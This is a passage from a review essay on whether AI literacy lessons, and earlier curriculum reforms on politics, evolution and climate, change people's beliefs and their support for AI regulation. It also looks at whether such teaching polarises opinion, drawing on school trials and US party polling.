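Discussion seems more likely to affect such views. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (2026) describes a course in which students debated cases, played roles and wrote about fairness, privacy and accountability. In a survey at the end, the course scored 4.65 out of 5 for engaging students in making judgements about AI. The discussions also led students to reconsider their first assumptions, but this survey cannot show whether they then wanted more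 rules or fewer.

According to Education Week (2025), researchers at a civics camp in the United States surveyed 43 pupils about to enter grades 6 to 9, before and after a lesson on the benefits, risks and ethics of generative AI. They also asked 13 of the pupils, in two groups, about the technology's advantages, drawbacks and reliability. Michelle Bauml, one of the researchers, said the pupils were "not all in or all out" on generative AI. A survey of 43 pupils can detect only large changes, and children at a civics camp are probably more used to discussing public questions than most of their classmates.

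### What pupils think before any lessons

Some pupils support strict standards for AI without being persuaded to. In *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026), a survey of German secondary school pupils, 95% agreed that AI tools need rigorous testing to ensure they work as expected. In their own words, pupils broadly agreed that regulation is essential and that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. They disagreed about who should take responsibility. Several named software developers, and a minority wanted schools to play a part.

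This survey measured existing opinions, so it cannot show whether lessons change them. As in the German telephone survey described earlier, agreement is already so high that lessons could hardly raise it. Pupils may agree less about whether the law should require testing, who should do the testing and what should happen to a product that fails.

Lessons might also affect support for rules by changing what pupils worry about. Heilala, Sikström and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception*, surveyed 163 students at a Finnish upper secondary school. The students rated their own skill with AI and ticked which of 14 concerns they had about using it for schoolwork. Those who rated their skill lower reported more concerns. They worried more about becoming less creative, thinking less critically, learning less, misusing AI or becoming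 addicted to it. Students who rated their skill higher were more likely to report concerns about bias, inaccuracy and cheating together.

If lessons had the same effect as greater skill, pupils would end up with fewer worries but might want more rules. A pupil who fears that AI will make her less creative can use it less. She can't do much on her own about a company's biased hiring system, so concern about bias is a better reason to want a law. But this is speculation, because the Finnish researchers did not ask about laws.

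The survey also can't show that skill causes the difference, because students who worry about AI may avoid it and so feel less skilled. The average self-rating was 16.8 out of 20, so even in the "low" group, many students thought they were fairly competent. Heilala and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in the number of concerns could be due to chance.

Measured concern about AI also depends on how researchers ask about risk. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports a survey of 139 students, most of them graduate students of technology in the United States. Students in AI-related fields were more concerned than others about risks the survey named, such as bias or loss of privacy. When the survey described an application without naming its risks, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, the same students saw less risk and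 were more willing to use it. A course could therefore appear to raise or lower perceived risk depending on which kind of question researchers asked afterwards.

### Two large trials in Chinese schools

Two randomised trials in China are much larger than the other school studies. *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI* describes a cluster randomised trial of an AI ethics workshop with 1,500 middle-school pupils in Chinese cities. In this kind of trial, researchers assign whole classes or schools, instead of single pupils, to have the lessons or not. The researchers presented the trial at a conference in Los Angeles in April 2026, but their abstract gives no results for the workshop's effect. It reports only that the school principal and pupils saw a critical need for such workshops.

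That trial measured ethical awareness, which is different from support for regulation. A pupil who becomes aware that a face recognition system treats people unfairly could want the government to ban it, the company to improve it or the school to stop using it.

Chen and colleagues (2026) registered another trial, *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, in March 2026. They planned to assign about 60 classes, with some 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8, to either a 45-minute lesson or their normal timetable. The lesson presents AI as a tool that adds to human abilities rather than a competitor that will replace people. They planned to measure how well pupils check AI-generated claims and what they think of AI, within two days and again after three months. They also planned to compare effects by gender, family background and interest in science and technology.

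The registration does not list support for regulation as an outcome. This is a missed opportunity, because the lesson is meant to make AI seem less threatening, and adults who see less danger in AI are less likely to want restrictions. The design is also harder to follow because one passage in the registration mistakenly refers to an "anti-fraud" module and to 25 classes per group, which makes 50 classes instead of 60.

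### An experiment on extreme opinions

The closest test of whether AI lessons polarise opinion involved university students. Duan, Ma'rof and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI*, randomly assigned 132 undergraduates at a university in northern China to learn about AI in one of three ways. Some took an online course called "Artificial Intelligence and Information Society", with expert lectures and question sessions. Others met for discussions with a trained facilitator, set roles and time limits. The rest studied at least two items a week from a list of articles, videos and case studies. Each group had two sessions a week for six weeks, or 12 to 18 hours in all.

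The students answered questions about their attitude to AI and about three uses of it on campus: personalised teaching and automatic marking, self-driving vehicles, and surveillance. The policy options ranged from adoption without regulation to restrictions for safety or privacy. Students answered on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 was neutral.

Duan and colleagues used the word "polarization" for extremity, not for a gap between groups. Their formula is

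extremity = |answer − 3|

The vertical bars mean that the sign is ignored, so answers of 2 and 4, which are both one point from the middle, have an extremity of 1. The researchers then subtracted each student's extremity before the six weeks from their extremity afterwards. They defined this measure only for attitudes, but they appear to have used it for policy opinions too.

The invented students in this table show what the measure captures and what it misses.

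| Student | Answer before | Answer after | Change in answer | Change in extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes sides | 2 | 4 | +2 | 0 |
| Moves down to neutral | 4 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Moves up to neutral | 2 | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Becomes firmer | 4 | 5 | +1 | +1 |

As in the gun control experiment, the measure can count a person who changes sides as unchanged. It also treats the second and third students as the same, although they moved in opposite directions.

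The next table gives the experiment's results as average changes in extremity.

| Way of learning | Attitude to AI, after six weeks | Attitude to AI, two weeks later | Opinions on AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught course | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.15 (p < .05) |
| Group discussion | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.03 (p = .54) |
| Self-directed reading | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.22 (p < .01) |

A change of −0.15 would result if three students in every 20 moved one step towards the middle and the others did not move. Average support for restrictions would fall if those three had favoured restrictions and rise if they had opposed them. The figures fit either case, so they cannot show whether the course made students want more regulation. They also cannot show whether any two groups of students, such as scientists and humanities students, moved closer together.

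The baseline figures in *Engagement modes and attitude polarization toward AI* make the direction even harder to work out. On surveillance, 39% of students favoured restrictions and 15% favoured adoption. On campus vehicles, 21% favoured restrictions and 38% favoured adoption. Yet the average answers were almost the same, at 3.3 and 3.4. If a high score meant the same thing for both uses, one of those averages would have to be about 3 or lower. Either the scoring changed direction between questions or some of the numbers are wrong.

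### How far to trust the result

Every group received teaching, so Duan and colleagues cannot rule out that something else, such as six weeks of news about AI, moved everyone's opinions in the same direction. Random assignment makes the comparison between formats more reliable. The gap between the course group and the reading group in how extreme their policy views were grew by 0.37 points, which shared news can't easily explain.

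Each group had only about 44 students, however, and they all came from one university. The policy questions were about campus shuttles, marking and security cameras, not laws on advanced AI. A student can want limits on cameras in her hall of residence without having an opinion on whether developers should have to test powerful models. The researchers did not report testing what students had learned, so the experiment compares ways of learning about AI but does not show that knowledge caused the changes.

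The paper reports two standard deviations for the same attitudes before the experiment, 0.86 and 0.20. On a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.86 puts the typical student about 0.69 points from the middle, so the course would have reduced extremity by roughly a fifth. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the typical distance is only 0.16 points, and the course would have removed almost all of the extremity. The larger figure is more plausible because about 15% of the students had strongly positive attitudes, averaging 4.42, and a standard deviation of 0.20 is incompatible with so many answers that far from 3.

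The paper has other mistakes. The researchers concluded that all five of their hypotheses were supported, but one test had a p-value of .19, which they called "marginally significant" even though the usual threshold is .05. The coefficient for the taught course is −0.32 in the text and +0.32 in the results table. The average for how often students encountered AI on social media is 3.45, on a scale that ends at 3. None of these errors shows that the main finding is wrong, but together they are a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

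The explanation for the result is also uncertain. Duan and colleagues think that taught courses encourage careful thought, while people who choose their own material favour what they already believe. But they also report that students who found the work mentally harder became more extreme, and they had expected the course to be at least as demanding as the reading. If it was, something else about the course, such as trust in its lecturers, must have outweighed the effect of that effort.

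The researchers suggest that Chinese students may defer more to teachers than students elsewhere do. If so, the course might have less effect in a country where students expect to argue with their lecturers. Students may also have answered more neutrally after the course because they thought their teachers would approve.

The experiment gives some reason to think that pupils who research AI on their own develop more extreme views than pupils guided by a teacher, even though its students chose from a prepared list rather than the whole internet. But those students were undergraduates, who are older than most pupils and have had more practice at judging sources, so the difference in schools could be larger or smaller.

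### Three lectures on AI policy

In *The AI Policy Module*, Weichert, Dunlap and colleagues (2025) asked about something close to support for AI rules. They gave graduate computing students in the United States three lectures, totalling nearly four hours. The first two covered how technology can carry political power and how algorithms can be biased, including in face recognition and criminal justice. The third covered how governments and companies make rules for AI, with examples from the United States, the European Union and China.

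The researchers asked 44 students before the lectures and 30 afterwards to rate 14 statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Ratings changed significantly for six statements, and the table gives the four most relevant to regulation.

| Statement, shortened | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| I worry about the ethical impact of current AI | 3.66 | 4.10 | .016 |
| Government and companies should do more to protect users | 3.82 | 4.23 | .003 |
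| Government and companies should do more to protect society | 3.95 | 4.33 | .0005 |
| Government regulates AI adequately at present | 2.41 | 2.67 | .047 |

Students agreed more strongly that government and companies should do more, but they were also slightly more satisfied with existing regulation. These answers are compatible, because the third lecture described rules that some students may not have known about, and they could learn that governments already do something and still want more. Average satisfaction was still below the midpoint of 3 after the lessons, so students on the whole still thought regulation was inadequate.

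Weichert and colleagues describe the change as greater support for government regulation, but the statements also mention companies. A student who opposes any new law but wants firms to build safer products voluntarily could agree with both statements about protection.

Changes in who answered could also produce these results. Suppose all 30 students in the second survey had also answered the first, and none had changed their minds. They would have averaged 4.23 on protecting users both times. For the whole class to average 3.82 before the lectures, the 14 students who later dropped out of the survey would need to have averaged about 2.9. That's a large difference, but possible if the students who cared least about ethics were also the least willing to fill in another survey.

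The p-values are probably also too low, because the statistical test treated the first survey's average as exact when it came from only 44 people. The study had no comparison group, and the lectures concentrated on harms and ways to control them. A module on AI's benefits for medicine might have moved students the other way.

Still, this is the most direct evidence that a course on AI can increase demand for protection. It is harder to apply to schools, because these students had chosen to study computing and many will go on to build AI systems. Pupils who know less could learn more from the same lectures, or find them too abstract to have any effect.

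### Adults who learn about AI

Courses for adults have had different effects on approval of AI and trust in it. *Educating the Public in Artificial Intelligence* (Kasinidou, Kleanthous and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a public online course from Cyprus with recorded lectures, live sessions and assignments. Participants' AI literacy and positive attitudes to AI both rose, as the knowledge-deficit model predicts. But only 169 of the 343 people who registered finished. People who finish a voluntary course probably like the subject more than those who give up, and pupils in a compulsory class don't have that choice.

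In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 274 American adults. One group played the part of a language model in training, predicting words and choosing between possible answers. The comparison group watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI. The role-play group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on a scale from 10 to 70, compared with 51.4 for the video group.

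Trust in AI fell in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 on a seven-point scale after the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 after the video. The difference between the groups was not significant. Fan and colleagues suggest that both activities may have reduced trust by discussing AI's limitations. They had no comparison group that did neither activity, so they could not tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

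As in the French workshop, people who did the role-play became more careful with chatbots. When a chatbot later asked them for money or promoted a particular hotel, the odds that it persuaded them were 42% lower than in the comparison group. They may have decided that they could now protect themselves, which could reduce their demand for rules, or that other people needed protection too, which could increase it. Fan and colleagues do not describe any measure of support for regulation.

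### The evaluations side by side

The table includes only studies in which people had lessons or were due to have them. "Not reported" means that the published summary mentions no such question.

| Study | Learners | Length | Control group | Regulation measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergh and colleagues | Australian pupils aged 12 to 17 (205 before, 163 after) | One day | No | No | Self-rated knowledge rose; no significant change in views of AI's effect on society |
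| Clerc and colleagues | French pupils aged 13 to 15 (116 in the analysis) | Two hours | Yes, not randomised | No | More careful use of a chatbot; no clear change in attitudes |
| *Bridging the Digital Divide* | Low-achieving pupils in Hong Kong | Eight weeks or four hours | Compared two formats | Not reported | AI literacy rose equally in both |
| *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* | Secondary students | One course | Not reported | Not reported | High ratings for engagement with judgements about AI |
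| Education Week | 43 American pupils at a civics camp | One lesson | Not reported | Not reported | Pupils had mixed views of generative AI |
| *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI* | 1,500 Chinese middle-school pupils | One workshop | Yes, randomised | No, ethical awareness | No effects in the abstract |
| *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era* | About 3,000 Chinese pupils planned | 45 minutes | Yes, randomised | No | Registration only |
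| Duan and colleagues | 132 Chinese undergraduates | 12 to 18 hours over six weeks | No untaught group; three randomised formats | Yes, for AI on campus | Extremity of policy opinions changed by −0.15 (course), +0.03 (discussion) and +0.22 (reading) |
| Weichert and colleagues | American graduate computing students (44 before, 30 after) | Three lectures | No | Yes, together with action by companies | More agreement that government and companies should do more |
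| Kasinidou and colleagues | 169 adults who finished a Cypriot online course | One course | Not reported | Not reported | AI literacy and positive attitudes rose |
| Fan and colleagues | 274 American adults | One short session | Yes, a video on AI history | No | Higher self-rated literacy after the role-play; trust fell in both groups |

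## Have earlier curriculum reforms changed political attitudes?

Most evaluated AI lessons lasted between an hour and a few weeks, and none of the evaluations followed pupils into adult life. Studies of other school subjects cover much longer periods and suggest that a curriculum can change people's beliefs for years. They also suggest that the Chinese government used new textbooks to make students trust it more. Support for specific policies has changed less consistently, and some policies gained no support.

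Several of these studies are natural experiments, in which researchers estimate the effects of a change that happened for other reasons, such as a reform that reached some regions before others.

### New politics textbooks in China

China's government rewrote the politics textbooks for senior high schools, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' beliefs. It introduced the new books between 2004 and 2010, in different years in different provinces, and only for pupils starting high school. Two pupils a year apart at the same school could therefore spend three years on different books and then sit different university entrance exams.

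For *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,954 undergraduates at Peking University in 2013. About two thirds had studied the new textbooks. The researchers compared how attitudes changed from one year group to the next in provinces that had switched to the new books with how they changed across the same year groups in provinces that hadn't. For example, if trust in officials rose by five points in a province that switched and by one point in a province that didn't, the books would account for four points. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between provinces and of any trend that affected all students of the same age. The results hardly changed when the researchers allowed for school spending and changes of provincial leader.

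The table shows the effects in standard deviations. A positive number means that students moved in the direction the government wanted.

| Attitude | Effect of the new books | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in government officials | +0.25 | .006 |
| Belief that China is democratic | +0.21 | .004 |
| Scepticism about free markets | +0.19 | .034 |
| Belief that officials are public-spirited and bribery is less common or useful | +0.16 | .015 |
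| Doubts about unrestrained democracy | +0.16 | .067 |
| Feeling Chinese rather than a citizen of the world | +0.07 | .51 |
| Inclusive view of ethnic minorities | +0.06 | .40 |
| Concern for the environment | −0.16 | .10 |

Students' views of how well the government works changed most clearly. The share who did not think a market economy is always preferable also rose, by 8.7 percentage points. National and ethnic identity hardly changed. The books had no clear effect on political activity such as voting, although students who had studied them were less likely to have invested in shares or bonds.

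The p-values in the table may be too low. When Cantoni and colleagues used a stricter method that allows for similarities among people from the same province, the p-value rose from .006 to .062 for trust in officials and from .034 to .074 for markets. The p-values for bribery and for China's democracy stayed just below .05.

The reform failed most clearly on the environment. The government wanted students to care more about it, but students who used the new textbooks were about three percentage points less likely to give the pro-environment answer to each of three questions, including whether they would pay more to protect it. None of these differences was statistically significant. Cantoni and colleagues suggest that students saw environmental protection as a threat to economic growth, and that the textbooks contained little about protecting the environment. The Chinese term for environmental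 protection appears four times in the new textbooks, compared with 282 times for "democracy".

Students might have just repeated what the books said, so the researchers asked questions that looked nothing like exam questions, and the answers varied widely. Trust in banks, charities and people in general did not change, so the books had not just made students more agreeable. But students who have learned which opinions the state prefers may still be careful about what they write, even in an anonymous survey.

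The new books do not appear to have divided students. Students whose parents belonged to the Communist Party started with different attitudes from other students, but the books' effects on the two groups did not differ significantly. Nor did the effects differ significantly between students who followed foreign media more closely and those who followed it less closely. In the formula given earlier, *b* was positive for several attitudes, and there was no clear sign that *d* differed from zero.

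All of these students attended one of China's best universities, and only 18.6% of undergraduates there answered the survey. The researchers later questioned 347 students who had not answered it. The effects among these students had the same direction as among the original respondents on 8 of 12 measures, but the result for doubts about unrestrained democracy was quite different.

AI lessons are unlikely to have effects this large. The politics course lasted three years, counted towards university entrance and presented one point of view, in a country with no legal opposition to argue for another. Beijing requires only eight class hours of AI a year. Where parents or political parties can object, a curriculum may backfire. Cantoni and colleagues cite evidence that policies meant to assimilate German-Americans in the early 20th century backfired.

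The result on trust may apply to AI literacy lessons better than the other results. People's trust in government may affect whether they want it to regulate AI, so a lesson could change pupils' support for AI rules without changing what they think of AI. A lesson that presents regulators as competent and honest could raise support, and one about a failed regulation could lower it.

### Evolution in American schools

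The American dispute over teaching evolution is a better guide to what happens when families disagree with a lesson. Each state sets science standards for its public schools. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, compared pupils who started high school just before and just after these reforms, using pupils in other states to account for national trends. He argues that the exact year of each reform was close to random because it depended on election dates and on when state education board members' terms ended.

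Arold used a score from 0 to 1 for how fully the standards covered evolution. A score of 0 means no coverage or an unscientific one, and 1 means very thorough coverage. His estimates compare the two extremes:

| Outcome | Average | Effect of going from 0 to 1, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on evolution that pupils answered correctly in grade 12 | 32% | +5.8 (p = .004) |
| Adults who said that humans developed from earlier animals | 58% | +33.3 (p = .003) |
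| 13 measures of religious belief and practice, averaged | 50% | −2.9 (not significant) |
| 17 measures of conservative political views, averaged | 43% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The effect on belief is very large, but no state is likely to see a change that large, because the average pupil already had standards that scored 0.65. Arold's estimate implies that going from that score to full coverage would raise belief in evolution by about 12 points. The estimate is also imprecise, because the survey included only about 1,800 adults. The 95% confidence interval for the full effect runs from roughly 12 to 54 points.

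The reforms affected belief much more than knowledge, perhaps because the knowledge questions were hard and a pupil who couldn't answer them might still remember that humans evolved. As noted earlier, some adults may also have given the textbook answer to the General Social Survey question without believing it. Arold points out that nobody gets marks for a correct answer in a survey, but people often like to get questions right anyway.

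Opponents of teaching evolution have long feared that it would weaken religion, but Arold found no sign that it did. He also found no average change in political attitudes. However, the margin of error on that average is about 10 points either way, and it is much wider for single questions. For example, people with fuller evolution lessons were 12 points less likely to want more government spending on scientific research, with a margin of about 27 points either way. The study could therefore have missed a substantial effect on support for a single policy.

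The effects also differed by religious upbringing. Compared with people raised without a religion, those raised in mainline Protestant churches, which tend to be more moderate, were 12 points less likely to believe in evolution, and those raised as evangelicals were 29 points less likely. Evolution lessons affected mainline Protestants most, which narrowed their gap with the non-religious but probably widened their gap with evangelicals. Whether the lessons seem to unite or divide people therefore depends on which groups a researcher compares. The same could be true of AI lessons if they mainly persuade pupils from families with moderate views.

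Arold's results depend partly on states that removed material, whereas countries are now adding AI to the timetable. When he analysed the two kinds of reform separately, cuts to evolution teaching clearly reduced both knowledge and belief. Expansions had small, statistically insignificant effects in the full sample, but the effects became larger and mostly significant when he excluded people whose standards scored in the top or bottom fifth. New AI lessons may therefore change beliefs less than the headline figure for evolution suggests.

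Biologists also agree about evolution, but experts disagree about AI rules, so a teacher cannot present the case for a rule as fact.

### Extra years of school in Europe

*Human Capital and Climate Change* (Angrist, Winseck and colleagues, 2024) is better suited than either of these studies to comparing beliefs with policy support, because it measured both on the same subject, climate change. It studied 41 reforms in 20 European countries that changed how long children had to stay at school. In 1963, for example, Italy raised the minimum from five years to eight. People born a little too early for such a law could leave sooner than people born a little later, so the researchers could estimate the effect of an extra year of school on people who would otherwise have left.

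The opinions come from a 2016 survey of about 33,000 adults aged 25 or over. The table shows how much an extra year of school changed the share of people who gave a pro-climate answer, meaning one at least as favourable as the median answer.

| Opinion | Change per extra year, in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The world's climate is changing | +2.8 | < .001 |
| Climate change has bad effects | +2.1 | .049 |
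| Worried about climate change | +1.6 | .022 |
| Worried about dependence on fossil fuels | +1.6 | .008 |
| Prefers cleaner sources of electricity | +0.5 | .196 |
| Supports subsidies for renewable energy | +2.1 | < .001 |
| Supports a ban on selling inefficient appliances | +1.1 | .079 |
| Supports higher taxes on fossil fuels | −0.6 | .314 |

On average, an extra year raised the five beliefs and worries by 1.9 percentage points and support for the three policies by 0.8 points. Support for subsidies rose as much as most of the beliefs did, but support for taxes did not rise. Angrist and colleagues suggest that people may hold firmer views on taxes, or may not see that a tax on fossil fuels and a subsidy for alternatives have similar effects. A simpler possibility is that people notice what a tax costs them more easily than what a subsidy costs them.

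An extra year raised the share voting for green parties by only 0.3 points, a relative increase of 4.3% that could easily be chance (p = .67). A 2023 version of the same paper, with 16 countries instead of 20, had reported a "substantial 35%" increase. So estimates from natural experiments can change a great deal when researchers add countries or revise the analysis.

The European reforms can't show what a course on climate change would do, because they added a year of general education. Most of the people affected were at school between the 1960s and the 1980s, and they may have thought differently about the climate in 2016 because they had better jobs, higher incomes or different friends. The main results are also averages across everyone, so they do not show whether the extra year brought left and right closer together.

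The findings on earlier reforms add a reason to ask pupils about several AI rules separately. More public money for AI safety research would be like a subsidy for wind power, because few people would notice the cost. A rule that made chatbots slower, more expensive or unavailable to teenagers would be more like a fuel tax. Pupils might learn the same facts about AI and come to support the research funding but not the chatbot rule.

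### Do climate lessons divide children?

Kahan and colleagues found that American adults who knew more science disagreed more about climate change. This may not hold for teenagers. *Overcoming skepticism with education* (Stevenson, Peterson and colleagues, 2014) examined how American adolescents' knowledge of climate change and their worldviews related to how they saw its risks. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson and colleagues, 2019) reports that worldviews filtered information only among children who understood little about the climate. Another 2019 article by Lawson and colleagues describes a "greater consensus" among adolescents who learn about climate change.

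Greater knowledge was associated with less disagreement among teenagers but more among adults. One possible reason is that teenagers' political identities are still forming, so they have less reason to defend a side. The kind of knowledge may also matter, since the study of teenagers tested climate knowledge, while Kahan and colleagues tested general science and numeracy. The finding for teenagers, like those from the adult surveys, is only a correlation.

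Lawson, Stevenson, Peterson and colleagues tested climate lessons in an experiment in coastal North Carolina. They randomly assigned 15 teachers to a climate course or a comparison group, and surveyed 238 families with children aged 10 to 14. The course had four classroom activities and an outdoor project, and the children also interviewed their parents. Parents and children rated their concern about climate change from −8 to +8.

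Concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who took the course than in the comparison group, or by 1.55 points more after adjustment for differences such as their starting level. The course seems to have had this effect on pupils of all kinds. In a summary published by their university, NC State, the researchers wrote that those who learned the science became more concerned, more hopeful and more motivated to act, and that this was true "across the board".

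### What the parents learned

The lessons also affected parents. Concern about climate change rose by an average of 4.29 points more among parents whose children took the course than among other parents. Lawson and colleagues report that it rose most among conservative parents, who had been the least concerned. If so, the lessons narrowed a political gap among the parents.

Surprisingly, the course changed parents' concern twice as much as their children's. Parents' concern still rose by 1.57 points more in the course group after the researchers allowed for the change in the children, so their analysis doesn't support their conclusion that the course reached parents entirely through the children. Scientific American reports that parents were invited to see the outdoor projects, so some may have learned about the climate there.

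The evidence that conservatives responded more is also weaker than it looks. For each point a child's concern rose, a typical parent's rose by about 0.82 points and a conservative parent's by about 0.94. The researchers report a p-value of .032 for the difference, but a difference of 0.122 with a standard error of 0.069 would normally give a p-value of about .08. Their claim that children influenced fathers more than mothers has the same problem. The reported p-value is .043, while the estimate and its standard error imply about .29.

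Conservative parents also started lower on the scale, so they had more room to rise. In both the course group and the comparison group, parents who started one point lower gained about a quarter of a point more, whatever their politics. Part of the conservatives' larger gain may therefore have come from their low starting point rather than from any special influence of their children. There was still no sign that the lessons provoked the backlash among conservative parents that a strong version of motivated reasoning might have led us to expect.

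The design of the interviews may have helped. The children asked their parents whether the weather had changed or the sea had risen locally, rather than asking about climate change, because the team wanted to make the subject "more ideologically neutral", as Danielle Lawson told Scientific American. A similar AI lesson could have pupils ask their parents whether they had ever received a scam call with a cloned voice, or whether software had ever helped decide one of their loan or job applications. That lesson might get a very different reception from homework that asked whether the government should regulate AI.

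If AI lessons influence parents, they could affect public support for AI rules long before the pupils can vote. But Lawson and colleagues measured parents' concern about climate change, not their support for any policy. A parent can worry more about rising seas and still oppose a carbon tax, and a parent who worries about deepfakes can still oppose AI rules.

### Do beliefs change more than policy preferences?

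These studies suggest that schools change what people think is true more easily than what they want governments to do, but the numbers only partly support this.

The best evidence comes from Angrist and colleagues, who asked the same people about climate beliefs and climate policies. An extra year of school raised beliefs by 1.1 percentage points more than policy support. The margin of error on that difference is about 1.1 points if we treat the two estimates as independent, which is only roughly right. When the researchers scored the answers on a continuous scale from 0 to 100, instead of dividing them at the median, the effects were 1.2 points for beliefs and 0.7 for policies. That difference of 0.5 is smaller than its margin of error of about 0.7. Beliefs probably moved more than policy support, but the difference may be due to chance, and much of it comes from the unpopularity of one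 tax.

A smaller effect on policy is also what we should expect if beliefs do influence policy preferences. Suppose 60% of pupils who think chatbots often make serious mistakes want compulsory safety tests, compared with 40% of other pupils. A lesson then convinces another 10 pupils in every 100 that such mistakes are common. If these pupils become as supportive as those who already thought so, the change in support is:

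10 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 2 percentage points

Belief has risen by 10 points, but support for the tests has risen by only 2. The two would rise equally only if everyone who held the belief wanted the tests and nobody else did. So a small change in support does not mean that pupils ignored the lesson or resisted its conclusions.

The evolution study is a poor test of the distinction, even though its results seem to fit it perfectly. Belief in evolution rose by 33 points while political views showed no clear change, but hardly any policy follows from the fact that humans evolved. Arold's survey questions covered subjects such as abortion, gun control and the death penalty, which biology lessons had given pupils little reason to reconsider. Opinion on prayer in public schools, one of the more closely related subjects, moved 6 points in the liberal direction, with a margin of error of about 20 points.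 By contrast, a good lesson on why AI systems fail would bear directly on whether companies should have to test them.

In China, students' preferences changed about as much as their beliefs. Their scepticism about free markets rose by 0.19 standard deviations, while their beliefs about officials, bribery and democracy changed by 0.16 to 0.25. As well as giving facts about markets, the new textbooks argued that markets left to themselves cause waste, instability and unfair inequality, and that state-owned companies are the backbone of the economy. Students' university places depended partly on this subject, and many students moved towards the textbooks' policy position.

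An AI course could resemble either the American biology lessons or the Chinese politics books. If it explains how AI systems work and where they fail, pupils will have to decide which rules would help, and they may disagree. If it teaches that AI ought to be audited and regulated, as one statement in the AILit Framework does, it is more likely to raise support directly. Such a rise would show that schools can persuade pupils to support a policy, but not that the knowledge-deficit model is right.

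## Which groups would AI lessons move, and in which direction?

A course that changes average opinion may affect some groups more than others. It can widen a gap only if groups already differ over AI rules or have some reason to respond differently. In the United States, majorities of both main parties want more regulation, although Democrats want it more often than Republicans. Women are warier of AI than men, and adults under 30 are warier than older people. Few researchers have tested whether learning about AI affects these groups differently, and almost all the polls below surveyed adults, so most conclusions about pupils are inferences.

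### Trust in the regulator and support for rules

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 American adults for the nonpartisan Pew Research Center (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). They found that 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Two years earlier, Republicans had been more doubtful than Democrats. The table gives the figures from Pew's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026).

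| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI effectively | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | All adults | 59% | 59% |

Between the two surveys, Donald Trump, a Republican, succeeded Joe Biden, a Democrat. The simplest explanation is that people trust a government more when their own party runs it.

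Distrust of companies was 59% in both years, but the gap between the parties grew from 1 point to 12, so opinion polarised while the average stayed the same. The Washington Times (2026) reports a similar split in a poll on companies' reputations. Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in 2024, and since then Democrats have become less favourable and Republicans more favourable.

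In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figures were 80% and 58% when researchers asked again in June and July.

Many Americans must therefore distrust the regulator and want more regulation. If 74% of Democrats distrust the government on AI and 77% think it has done too little, the share who hold both views is at least:

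74 + 77 − 100 = 51%

For Republicans, the same sum gives at least 14%. These figures are approximate because they combine two surveys of different people.

People can also lack confidence in regulators for opposite reasons. Someone who expects officials to give in to technology companies has a reason to want stricter laws, while someone who expects them to write clumsy rules that block useful products has a reason to want fewer. A lesson about a regulator's failures could therefore lower trust among all pupils and still divide them over what the law should be.

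Even the Annenberg question partly measures opinions of the government, because it asks people to judge what the government has done so far. In the summer survey, 31% of Republicans said it had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said it had done too much. So the parties differ mainly in how many are satisfied with present regulation, and some Republicans may have said they were satisfied out of loyalty to the president.

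Questions about specific rules avoid some of this difficulty. The Program for Public Consultation, at the University of Maryland, gave people background information and arguments for and against each policy it asked about. Its *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports that majorities of both parties supported rules on deepfakes and on AI that makes decisions in areas such as healthcare and banking, as well as a treaty against AI weapons that fire autonomously. In 2026 it surveyed competitive states and districts, and *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that in nearly all of them every proposal had the support of two thirds of each party.

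Reading the arguments is a little like having a balanced lesson, and the parties were not on opposite sides afterwards. But the surveys apparently had no comparison group that answered without reading the arguments, so they can't show whether the arguments brought the parties closer together or pushed them slightly apart.

People disagree more about AI rules when they think the rules might set the United States back in competition with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, compared with 34% of Democrats. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but were split on whether to slow down and risk falling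 behind. Even when faced with this trade-off, more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). A lesson that presents AI as a race between countries could still divide American pupils more than one about how AI systems fail.

### How party cues could create a divide

A party cue is a signal from political leaders about which position belongs to their side. Drummond and Fischhoff suggested that well-informed people are more likely to notice such cues. Party cues could therefore make knowledge of AI look divisive even when it isn't.

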